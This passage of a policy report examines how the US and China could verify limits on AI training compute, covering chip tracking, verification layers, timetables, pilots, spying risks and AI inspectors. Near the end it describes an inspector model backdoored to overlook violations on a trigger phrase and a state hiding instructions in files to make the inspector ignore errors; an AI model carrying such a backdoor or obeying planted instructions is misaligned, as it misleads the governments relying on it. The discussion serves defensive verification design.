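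The assumption most likely to fail is that the list of chips is complete, because inspectors cannot sample unlisted chips. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute smugglers have brought into China, cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests a Singaporean cloud company has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. If so, one company's missing chips could be enough for the forbidden run. American officials are poorly equipped to find such chips. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the agency that enforces US export controls has a small budget and outdated technology, and the $450 million the Trump administration requested for 2027 would not fully solve the problem.

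*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) summarises a proposal for the United States and China to track 98.5% of chips through audited sites. The remaining 1.5% of today's stock would be 300,000 chips. If one government controlled all of them and could connect them, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. This tracking therefore could not enforce a limit at that size, though it might support a limit on much larger runs.

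The task also gets harder every year, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed halved each year, the governments would have to lower the threshold to match. After three years, a violator would need about 3,600 chips for 100 days instead of 29,000, and 10,000 random checks would no longer have a 90% chance of detecting the missing chips.

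### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. It draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. Each layer, if fully built, could in principle check compliance on its own, so a violator would have to get past all of them. The table gives the state of each layer.

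| Layer | Readiness | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Security features in chips** | Basic versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them | Designs that rivals can examine, a way to check that a finished chip matches its design, and adoption by chipmakers |
| **Network taps** | Similar commercial devices exist | Taps suited to AI clusters, a way to confirm from the data that a cluster did only its declared work, and small clusters that both sides trust |
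| **Analog sensors** | Power meters exist, but the analysis is immature | Good estimates of the power each task should use, tests for faked records, and tamper-proof enclosures |
| **Whistleblower programmes** | Could start soon | Protection from governments, and evidence of how often insiders would come forward |
| **Interviews with staff** | Could start soon | Evidence of how well interviewers can detect lies |
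| **National intelligence** | Already in use | Better information about foreign compute, and findings that other countries can check |

Many AI chips already contain a protected area that can record which program ran and sign the record. Egan explained that this lets a willing owner prove facts such as which model it ran, but doesn't let an inspector find out what an unwilling owner did. Rival governments would also have to trust the company that made the chip, and Beijing has little reason to trust an American supplier on a matter of national security. Chips that turned out to be insecure might need replacing.

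A network tap copies the data that chips exchange so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. Engineers could fit taps to existing data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) sets out a design that uses passive splitters in optical fibres and needs no processor that both sides trust. It estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as a small team. According to Cankaya, taps are better suited to inference than to training because chips exchange far more data during training. To verify a rule about training runs, inspectors might have to place taps around an entire cluster or record only random samples of the data inside it.

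Analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electrical power. If a data centre draws enough power to keep 50,000 chips busy but its operator declares work for only 30,000, inspectors can ask about the rest. But it is hard to know how much power the declared work should have taken, since the operator can always say that its software ran inefficiently. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could distinguish training from other work by power readings alone if a well-resourced state tried to disguise it. They think inspectors would do better if they could see the code for a while and learn what each kind of work looks like.

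Taps and sensors probably both need small trusted clusters to analyse the data they collect, so a flaw in those clusters could weaken both layers of verification at once.

The remaining layers rely on people. Suppose 200 employees know about a secret training run, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, there is about an 87% chance that at least one will report it. With 20 employees the chance falls to 18%, and a government that picks loyal staff or threatens their families could reduce it much further. AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so a secret project may need fewer people. This would weaken whistleblower programmes and interviews, which depend on people who know about the project.

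Intelligence agencies can search for hidden AI projects without the other side's permission, but a government that accuses a rival using secret evidence may be unable to convince anyone else. The search could also become a cover for stealing secrets.

Baker and colleagues conclude that the personnel-based layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably evade the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. So the layers available soonest are the least exact. Chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but they need the most new technology. Even exact measurement would establish only that a run stayed below the threshold. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that whether the threshold keeps anyone safe is a separate problem.

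### Estimates of the time needed

Published estimates range from no time at all to several years, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Time | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections to count chips | Could start immediately | Countries let inspectors in |
| Scher and Thiergart | Designing and testing one device to fit to existing chips | Under 2 years | Work starts early; installation takes longer |
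| Harack and colleagues | Verifying rules on AI in data centres | A few years | Serious effort and major investment |
| Fist | A new chip that supplies most of the world's compute | At least 2 years | The design is already finished |
| Fist | A basic system using existing chip features and inspections | 12 months | Inspectors make up for weak technology |
| Egan | Tamper-proof monitoring devices | Well over a year | More engineers join the field |
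| *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* | Verification technology that requires no trust | 1–2 years | The two governments cooperate |
| Cankaya | Putting a retrofitted system into data centres | Weeks or months, as a target | The parts already exist and work |

Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years is for a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They say the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research before anyone could use them. But Harack and colleagues think states could verify some agreements with existing hardware. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, so verification could take less than the few years they estimate.

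Fist arrives at two years because chipmakers fix a design about a year before the first chips leave the factory, then need at least another year to make enough of them to supply most of the world's compute. The two years start once a secure design is finished. Nobody appears to have one yet, since Baker and colleagues still list secure designs as a research problem.

Having new chips supply most of the world's compute would not be enough either. If the stock of chips doubles every year, new chips will make up half of it after a year of production, but old chips will take more than four years to fall below 5% of the total. Their number will fall only if owners retire them, and 29,000 are enough for the forbidden run. So even if the new chips worked perfectly, governments would still need retrofitted devices or close supervision for the older ones.

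The 12-month system would combine the security features in today's chips with human inspections, so it wouldn't need new chips. Fist called the chip features extremely brittle on their own because they are easy to tamper with. Inspectors would have to compensate for that weakness, and Scher and Thiergart likewise argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. This would save time, but rival governments would have to accept more intrusive visits than they would need to accept a few years later.

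All these figures are expert judgements, and most come from people who want verification to succeed. No one has yet compared them with a finished system. They also mostly leave out the time rivals would need to accept a working device, which was a major source of delay in nuclear monitoring.

### A possible timetable

The next table combines the estimates with some precedents. It assumes that both governments want an agreement, pay for the work and begin everything they can at once. Durations without a precedent or published estimate are guesses.

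| Work | Months after the decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Set up whistleblower channels and interviews | 0–6 | No new technology needed |
| Recruit inspectors and agree on access | 0–7 | The INF Treaty took under seven months |
| Count the declared chips | 7–12 | INF inspectors took two months, but had far fewer items to count |
| Build retrofitted devices and attack them in two rounds | 0–21 | Scher and Thiergart's estimate of under two years |
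| Test the devices jointly in both countries | 21–27 | The Joint Verification Experiment took nine months |
| Manufacture and install the devices | 27–33 | Somewhat slower than Cankaya's target |
| Finish a secure chip design | 0–12 | A guess |
| Prepare production and make the new chips | 12–36 | Fist's estimate of at least two years |
| Search for undeclared chips and sites | 0 onwards | No natural end |

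On these assumptions, a basic system of inspectors, interviews and existing chip features could be working after a year, and retrofitted devices after almost three. If the governments decided in December 2026, the devices would be in place around September 2029. Staff at the leading AI companies have told Fist they expect that within 18 months, or by around the end of 2027, an AI system will be able to design and build its own successor. If they are right, only the basic system could be ready in time.

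The governments could work on most of the rows in parallel, but the steps for each retrofitted device have to happen in order. Engineers build it, a red team (a group assigned to attack it) looks for weaknesses, the engineers repair it, and the red team tries again. If building takes nine months and each later step takes four, the sequence takes 21 months. Another round of repairs and attacks would add eight. More money could pay for several competing designs, which would improve the chance that one of them survives, but each design would still have to go through these steps in order.

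Skipping the second round would be tempting but risky. Cankaya points out that a state could secretly practise its attacks on copies of the equipment and use only those that worked reliably, so inspectors might never see a failed attempt. However, to avoid getting caught, a cheating state would have to get past every random check.

Testing would also have to establish how often the equipment raises false alarms. Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of tasks a day. If it screened 5 million and wrongly flagged one in a million, inspectors would have to explain five false alarms a day. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations, which must end by determining whether the cause was error or malice. Governments would have to negotiate this procedure, and the timetable includes no extra time for that.

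### What exists at the end of 2026

On 28 July 2026, people from all the major AI developers sent a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. More than 1,300 employees signed it, according to the 2026 policy proposals of the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP notes that the letter gave no specific reasons for its main claims, including that the companies are close to automating AI research. The request still matters for the timetable because these companies own many of the data centres where engineers would have to test verification equipment.

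IFP reports that, even on optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. Fist gave almost the same figure, but he works at IFP, so his figure is not independent confirmation. The field has no reserve of trained people like the one the INF inspection agency drew on. But Fist pointed out that many thousands of people already work on related problems, such as attacking supposedly tamper-proof chips, so the field could grow quickly if someone paid them to switch.

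Two small companies run the most visible pilots. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing operates a testbed with H100 servers at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The institute's red team decides how to attack the equipment, and *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says that Lucid Computing does not see the test plan in advance. Before testing began, the two sides agreed on rules for publishing results, and the team will publish failures too. These are good rules, because a company that wrote its own tests would be tempted to leave out the hardest ones.

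Lucid also offers researchers free access to a test space in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish their findings. According to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the test space has one cabinet so far and may not get any AI chips.

The clearest published measurement is of how long it takes to wipe chips' memory. Inspectors might want to erase everything a group of chips has stored, so that an undeclared project could not continue from one week to the next. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes initial experiments with H200s and reports that a provable wipe would take about 24 hours on a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, because writing to its disks is slow. Amodo estimates that a wipe excluding the disks would take about 43 minutes. Done weekly, the full wipe would take up 14% of a data centre's working time, and the shorter one 0.4%. Cankaya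 wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The full wipe therefore looks too expensive to do weekly, and the shorter one would fit that budget only if inspectors can deal with the disks in some other way.

This result measures speed and does not test resistance to attack. Cankaya's paper also lists several parts of his design that nobody has yet built or demonstrated, though most of the components are commercially available. The pilots are therefore near the start of the 21 months that the timetable allows for building and attacking devices, and their scale is much smaller than a treaty would need.

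Work has started slowly partly because the equipment is expensive. IFP says a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, while an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. It wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to lead a consortium with industry that would provide shared hardware, award grants and build a fully verifiable data centre. Fist said CAISI had about 30 staff and a budget of about $15 million, and IFP proposes at least $84 million a year.

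IFP proposes a contest in which each team would receive a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others. Organisers would award prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught and for proving that another team had broken one. This could speed up the red-team stage by having many groups attack several designs at once. It would also produce evidence of how often cheating succeeds, which verification research badly lacks. But the contestants would have less money and secrecy than a state, so a design that survived the contest could still fail against a state.

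Fist suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic could start by verifying an agreement with each other. Because they are rivals with secrets to protect, a trial between them would test the equipment well. It would hardly test the politics between rival states, since the two companies share a legal system and could settle disputes in court.

The lack of Chinese participation has been the largest gap. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a meeting of about 40 people in Berkeley, California, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Participants mostly agreed that the first things to build were devices that engineers can add to existing data centres and a secure cluster to check the declared work. They disagreed about how much a working system would change leaders' minds. They found that mainland China had essentially no researchers working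 on verification for AI treaties.

On 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a report by twelve authors from the United States, China and elsewhere. It groups the available methods into three kinds, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. They also consider how the two countries could carry out research that both would trust.

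Joint research could save more time than another American prototype. In 1958, Soviet and Western scientists at least shared a body of seismology to argue about. If Chinese engineers first see a monitoring device when the United States asks to install it in their data centres, they will want to take it apart and run their own attacks on it. Six months will then be much too short for the joint trial.

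## AI as analyst and inspector, and the risk of spying

Chinese engineers who took apart an American monitoring device would want to know what it could reveal about their data centres besides compliance. AI gives them more reason to worry, because software that can find signs of cheating in large amounts of data can also find other secrets there. AI might also reduce the risk of spying if a sealed AI system examined the data and its only output to the other government was whether the data centre's owner had followed the rules.

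AI could help with verification in three ways. It can sort monitoring data, such as satellite images, seismic signals and video from nuclear plants. It can help engineers design verification equipment and look for weaknesses in it. It could act as an inspector that reads secret material and reveals only what the states have agreed to share. Software has sorted seismic data for decades, but no arms control treaty relies on an AI inspector.

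### Sorting monitoring data

The third worldwide test by the Group of Scientific Experts shows roughly how much work sorting software can do. The error rates described earlier mean that on an average day analysts accepted about 49 events the software proposed, rejected about 49 others and added five it had missed.

Those programs were much cruder than today's AI, but they already did most of the searching. A wrong proposal wasted only a little of an analyst's time, but a false accusation of cheating would do far more harm. When cheating is rare, even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms.

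Suppose software checks 100,000 buildings for signs of an undeclared data centre, and ten of them contain one. If the software detects 95% of the real sites and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings, it will flag nine or ten real sites and about 1,000 buildings with no data centre, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be correct.

The software is still very useful, because it cuts the search from 100,000 buildings to about 1,010. But visiting them all would take a third as many trips as the IAEA's annual total of inspections and field checks. A second check with the same error rates, but based on different evidence such as electricity use, would leave about nine real sites and ten innocent ones.

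Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if governments treated every technical fault as deliberate cheating, and cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as an example of the danger. But a government that expects its rival to dismiss odd readings as malfunctions has less reason to fear getting caught cheating.

AI can also sort measurements from data centres. Cankaya describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read records of chips' power use, temperature and memory use. It judged whether the chips were training a model or running one, estimated the model's size, and listed the signals it had used. An analyst can check that list, which makes it more useful than an alarm alone. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how customers use Claude, gives the company's staff only high-level summaries. It catches coordinated misuse, but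 Anthropic has deliberately not connected it to automatic enforcement. A treaty body would have even more reason to have people review an alarm before making an accusation.

### Testing the equipment

There is less evidence on how much AI can help develop verification tools. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, gives a small example from building an AI inspector for private software. He asked the inspector to compare a draft of his paper with the program he had written. The draft described a limit on how many questions an outsider could ask, but he had not yet programmed it, and the inspector reported that it was missing. He then used the inspector to check that the program matched the paper.

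Such checks could shorten the rounds of attack and repair that a monitoring device needs. But a state that plans to cheat can also use AI to look for flaws, so faster testing makes the equipment more trustworthy only if the defenders find the important flaws first.

### Why access can be dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, cannot fully explain why arms control is rare, because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival see enough. But the rival may also see things it could use in a war or an arms race. They model this transparency-security trade-off with two states, in which state A wants to monitor state B, which could arm in secret.

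In an example of the model with invented numbers, the two states have 100 points of value to divide. B can insist on 40 points while unarmed and 60 once it has a new weapon. Each attempt to build the weapon uses up 1 of B's points and has a 20% chance of success, so arming takes five attempts on average and wastes 5 points. Without an agreement, B will arm. A expects this and offers B less in the meantime, so on average B ends up with 40 points and A with 55.

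An agreement would save the 5 wasted points, so A can offer B up to 45 to stay unarmed. Suppose B accepts and then secretly makes one attempt. It pays 1 point and has a 20% chance of getting the weapon. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability *d* and B falls back to 40. Otherwise B keeps its 45. B's expected value from cheating is therefore:

−1 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × (40*d* + 45(1 − *d*)) = 47 − 4*d*

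This is more than 45 unless *d* is at least 0.5, so A needs enough access to detect at least half of failed attempts. More generally, let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *c* its cost, *S* the value that the agreement saves, and *G* what B gains from having the weapon. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, B will comply if:

*S* × (*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)) ≥ *sG* − *c*

That access must also be safe for B. Suppose an attack on B is worth 50 to A, or 54 if A can use what the inspectors learned. B could instead throw the inspectors out and arm openly, which would be worth −1 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 43 to B. The two alternatives total 54 + 43 = 97, so the 100 points available can be divided so that both states prefer the agreement. If the inspectors' knowledge raised the value of an attack to 60, the total would be 103, and no division could satisfy both.

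So an agreement is possible only if B can safely give enough access to deter cheating. An "attack" in this model can mean war, sanctions, a covert attempt to overthrow B's government, or an arms race in which A exploits what it has learned.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon was, because B could allow perfect monitoring at no risk. A would be no worse off militarily than without an agreement, and both would avoid the cost of arming. Reducing what inspectors learn by accident can therefore be as valuable as improving their instruments.

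Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three historical settings. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspections after the Gulf War because it feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreements of that period limited large warships, which governments could count reliably through espionage. During the Cold War, most US-Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

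The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't mean that secrecy explains 40% of failed agreements. The model also assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, so it leaves out the problem of the 1,000 innocent buildings.

Coe and Vaynman also think domestic opponents can block agreements only because the trade-off is usually severe. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is hard to reconcile with that view. Distant seismometers exposed few Soviet secrets, yet American officials who doubted or disliked the treaty delayed its ratification for years. Solving the secrecy problem would remove one large obstacle, but a government that did not want an agreement could still find other reasons to refuse.

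### Data centres and dual use

How severe the trade-off is depends partly on the technology. Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this affects cooperation between states. According to Daley, the paper stresses how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into civilian industry. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets.

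AI data centres fall in between. They are easier to find than a small laboratory, but the same chips may serve customers, train new models and work for an intelligence agency. Inspectors who measured a training run could learn how quickly a country can put its chips to military use and where its bottlenecks are. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the trade-off is more severe when a facility holds other secrets, and worse still in a country whose government conceals a great deal. China would therefore probably have more to lose from open access than the United States, although American AI companies also have valuable secrets.

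Vaynman's work on emerging technology adds that the inspected state needs to see that it can control the information that monitoring collects. Daley extends this into a requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. It would not be enough for inspectors to promise to ignore whatever else they see.

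### How better analysis could make agreement harder

Daley thinks improvements in AI could make this requirement harder to meet. Even brief reports that a laboratory is complying might show how often it runs experiments. Records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with satellite images, power use, hiring and scientific papers to work out when the next model is due. It could also store the data and search it again years later with better AI.

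A state that fears spying will hand over less data, which makes its rival less sure that the state is complying. The rival then asks for more access, and opponents of the agreement in the rival state use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, so the inspected state becomes more worried about spying. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement.

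This danger is plausible, but better analysis alone does not create it. Suppose new software doubles both the chance of detecting cheating and the military value of what inspectors learn from a given amount of data. The inspected state could then provide half as much data, which would return both to their earlier levels. Better analysis makes agreement less likely only if it improves spying more than it improves detection.

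Evidence about a training run is most useful while the rival can still respond, but stored data could keep revealing secrets long afterwards. The inspected state also cannot know what its rival's software will be able to infer in five years, so it will tend to assume the worst. Both problems are much smaller if the data never leave the inspected country.

### An inspector that forgets

AI inspectors are an attempt to reduce the risk of spying during inspections. According to an article in Lawfare, people notice and remember things they were not sent to look for. Software can be written without any function for remembering or transmitting what the inspection does not require, and both governments can examine every byte of it beforehand. This is the main argument for keeping people out of the most sensitive part of an inspection. People would still have to design the test, guard the equipment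 and decide what to do about the result.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a capable AI model could act as a trusted third party if its inputs and outputs were limited, its handling of information was controlled and its memory was erased between uses. An inspection by such a model would have five steps.

1. The two governments agree on the model, the software around it, the question and the permitted answers. They might ask whether any job in a data centre's records trained an undeclared model.
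2. The owner gives the other side a digital fingerprint of each file. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if the owner changed the file.
3. Technicians load the model and the files into a sealed computer with no outside connection.
4. The model reads the files and chooses one of the permitted answers. A simple filter blocks anything else.
5. Both governments receive the answer, and the computer erases everything except the records they agreed to keep.

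The procedure resembles the information barriers proposed for warheads, but an AI model can answer questions that are much harder to define than whether a container holds a certain amount of plutonium. Cryptographers can already use zero-knowledge proofs to prove some exact mathematical statements without revealing the data behind them. Rowstron argues that these proofs are poorly suited to questions of judgement, such as whether a program does what its documentation describes. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether someone could quickly check an AI system's output while the underlying data stay confidential. For example, a company might want evidence that an AI-designed drug works as claimed before it commits to a partnership.

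### What the tests have found

Rowstron's inspector follows most of these steps. An outsider sends questions, and an AI model searches the owner's files and replies only with "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The owner can limit the outsider to 40 questions and the model to 50 file requests per question.

Rowstron tested the system on 21 public programs that accompanied published computer science papers, treating the code as private. Two of the questions were whether the program did what the paper described and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. When given the right paper, the system answered "yes" in 37 of 42 cases, and Rowstron judged that the other five answers, though unexpected, seemed correct. When given a randomly chosen wrong paper, it answered "no" all 42 times.

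That is a good result, but the test was easy. A random paper usually describes something different from the program, whereas a government hiding a violation would supply records that were almost right. Even if the 42 answers were independent, a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

The system was less consistent on matters of judgement, such as whether the code was complete or of production quality. These answers should not have depended on the paper, but 18 of the 63 changed when Rowstron supplied the wrong paper. He thought most of the 18 were borderline cases. Governments could avoid some of these cases by writing narrower questions into a treaty, though they would need time to agree on the questions too.

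Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. When Rowstron gave an AI coding tool full access to the same material, it finished all 21 programs in under two hours, with some hints from a person. Protecting the code therefore made the work at least three times slower, but each audit still took far less time than the days or weeks that negotiators might spend arranging a visit.

The test has other important limits. Rowstron simulated the secure hardware on an ordinary processor and did not check every answer by hand. The model ran remotely, so its provider could see some of the private code.

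### How much a short answer can reveal

Rowstron calculates that his inspector can reveal at most about 80 bits of information in a session. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among four replies reveals at most two bits, so 40 such choices reveal at most 80. Eighty bits is far too little to copy an AI model, which takes up billions of bytes.

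That much information could still reveal an important secret. Forty-nine bits can identify any square metre of the Earth's surface. A rival could not obtain a whole 256-bit encryption key in one session, but it might in four sessions if it could ask whatever it liked. The two governments could prevent this by approving every question in advance and counting disclosures over the life of the treaty instead of session by session. Even a single bit could reveal whether a data centre does military work, and Cankaya warns that a few leaked bits could matter where the computer handles model weights and customers' data.

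*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a related problem in systems where AI models argue a question before a judge. Under certain assumptions, even an accurate record of the argument can reveal a hidden fact, and longer exchanges reveal more. Breaking off an exchange can also reveal information. An inspection system would therefore need rules for failures and repeated attempts, and Cankaya lists how much leakage to allow for them as an open question.

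Telling an AI model to be discreet does not reliably stop it from leaking information. *AgentPrivArena* (2026) measured how often AI agents built on five models leaked private information. An instruction to protect privacy reduced the average leak rate only from 46.8% to 43.0%. Auditing the agents' behaviour as they worked reduced it to between 17.8% and 26.5%, depending on the privacy standard. The agents remained about as helpful on average, although in one task the audit removed so much that the final message contained no answer. The study did not test treaty inspections, and its agents had much more freedom than a system limited to four words. The results are still a strong reason to enforce that limit outside the model.

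Daley cites minimal-disclosure research that bears more directly on his argument. The researchers demonstrated a way to measure and reduce information leakage in six limited verification tasks. This suggests a government may be able to get the evidence it needs while learning less about everything else, which would weaken the feedback between better monitoring and greater secrecy. Daley cautions that the work does not show a whole verification system could keep secrets from a hostile state. Such a state could combine the answers with intelligence from other sources, which no filter inside the inspection room can control.

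Companies have begun to try similar arrangements. According to Lawfare, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran a demonstration in which participants could inspect the code before it processed their private data. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described a pilot in which outside evaluators test its Gemini models without seeing the weights, while Google cannot see the test questions. The pilot runs on Google's cloud service. Evaluators who mainly worry about commercial secrecy may accept that, but the Chinese government would be unlikely to.

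### Who checks the inspector

Rival governments would have to trust the hardware, the model and the erasure. Harack and colleagues call a version of this problem "who watches the watchers". They propose a system that includes a data centre that both sides have verified, where computers can process private information from either side. The data centre would put the most sensitive work in one place that both could examine closely, but they would first have to agree that it was secure.

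Many designs rely on a protected area in a processor that keeps the computer's owner from seeing or changing what runs inside. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a way for several parties to check the work of an AI model running in such an area. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could keep out a well-resourced state. Rivals would also again have to trust the supplier.

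Cankaya would therefore put three small groups of computers in a sealed room inside the inspected country's data centre. The inspected state would trust one group, the inspecting state another and a third party the last, and each would come from different suppliers. All three would receive the same data, and an answer would leave the room only if their outputs matched. The room might need only three server racks, so guards could watch it much more closely than a full data centre. If the equipment never left, the inspected state would also have less to fear if its data were not fully erased.

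Comparing the computers would expose tampering with one of them but not a fault in the model, because three computers that nobody had tampered with should produce the same wrong answer when running the same model on the same data. If China built the model, it might have trained it to overlook a violation whenever a certain phrase appeared in the records. An American model might have a hidden bias towards reporting Chinese violations. Checking every line of code would not rule out such flaws, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an open research question.

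The inspected state could also attack an honest model by hiding instructions in its own files, such as an order to ignore errors. Rowstron accepts that his system cannot reliably prevent this, but it keeps a signed record of which files the model read so that the outside party could later prove the attack in court. Rival states have no such court, and only the owner of the files, here the inspected state, can decrypt the detailed record. A treaty would need a different arrangement, perhaps with a third party holding part of the key.

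To avoid the problem of a shared model, each government could supply its own. Suppose each model wrongly flags 2% of innocent cases, and their errors are independent. If an investigation requires flags from both models, only 0.04% of innocent cases are investigated, but the inspected state could hide every violation by supplying a model that never flags anything. If one flag is enough, this tactic fails, but the false-alarm rate rises to about 4%. The inspecting state could also program its model to raise alarms as an excuse for more access.

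Investigations would then need to begin with something less intrusive than a visit, such as a second question or a larger sample of records. Even so, governments may accept separate models more readily than a shared one. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms in two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other directly. To use a shared AI inspector, Washington and Beijing would have to give up that arrangement and rely on a machine whose reasoning neither could fully check.

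## Commitments that require less trust

Washington and Beijing would need to trust each other, or an AI inspector, less if neither could gain from cheating. Fast detection can remove that gain as soon as an agreement takes effect, without years of good conduct first. How fast detection must be depends on what a cheater would gain and how soon.

### How fast detection must be

Suppose two states deal with each other over many periods. While both hold back, each gets *R* per period. A state that starts cheating gets *T* per period for *L* periods, until its rival discovers the violation and arms at once. From then on both arm, and each gets *P* per period. In the earlier table of two states deciding whether to arm, *T* was 5, *R* was 3 and *P* was 1.

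Governments usually care less about distant payoffs than about immediate ones. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, expresses this. A payoff one period away counts for δ times its full value, one two periods away for δ², and so on. Getting *R* in every period is then worth *R*/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings *T* for *L* periods and *P* ever after, which is worth:

(*T*(1 − δᴸ) + *P*δᴸ) / (1 − δ)

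Compliance pays if *R*/(1 − δ) is at least that much. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

δᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is one half. If δ is 0.9, δᴸ falls to one half when *L* is about 6.6, so the longest tolerable detection lag is about 6.6 periods. The next table shows how this limit changes with the payoffs and the cheater's patience.

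| Payoffs | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 13.5 |
| Cheating is more tempting (*T* = 9) | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| An arms race does less harm (*P* = 2) | 1.8 | 3.8 | 7.9 |

The formula doesn't include A's opinion of B's character, so A doesn't have to wait for the 23 clean periods of the earlier example. A still has to judge B's payoffs correctly, and now B's patience too. A government that expects to lose power soon, or expects the AI race to end within months, has a low δ, so only very fast detection will deter it.

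The time inspectors take to discover a violation usually varies. If they have an 11% chance of discovering one in each period, the average lag is nine periods. This deters B about as well as a fixed lag of 6.6 periods, because early discovery reduces a cheater's gain by more than late discovery increases it.

### Breakout time

If a period is a year, the formula tolerates a lag of more than six years. That is absurd for a weapon that could settle the rivalry in one, because the formula assumes that the victim can always restore the balance by responding. If cheating brings a decisive advantage after a breakout time *K*, the victim has to discover the violation and finish responding before then:

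detection lag + response time < *K*

Averages are a poor guide. If a violation has an 11% chance of being discovered in each period, 49% of violations stay hidden for six periods. Monitoring that deters slow cheating could therefore fail about half the time against a rival that needs only six periods to win.

The forbidden training run described earlier would take 29,000 chips about 100 days. Suppose the finished model would give its owner a decisive advantage, and the other government needs 60 days to confirm the evidence and act. Inspectors would then have 40 days from the start of the run to find a missing chip. At 10,000 random checks a year, they would find one after 25 days on average, but there would still be a 20% chance of finding none within 40 days. Cutting that chance to 5% would take about 19,000 checks a year.

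A government that diverted four times as many chips could finish in 25 days. Inspectors would probably notice sooner, since more chips would be missing, but a 60-day response would come too late even if they noticed on the first day. Since more inspectors cannot solve this problem, the other government would have to decide faster, probably by agreeing on its response in advance.

Nuclear inspectors have used a version of this rule for decades. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary starts with the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. It then estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb parts, and sets a goal for detecting a sudden diversion.

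| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same elements in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

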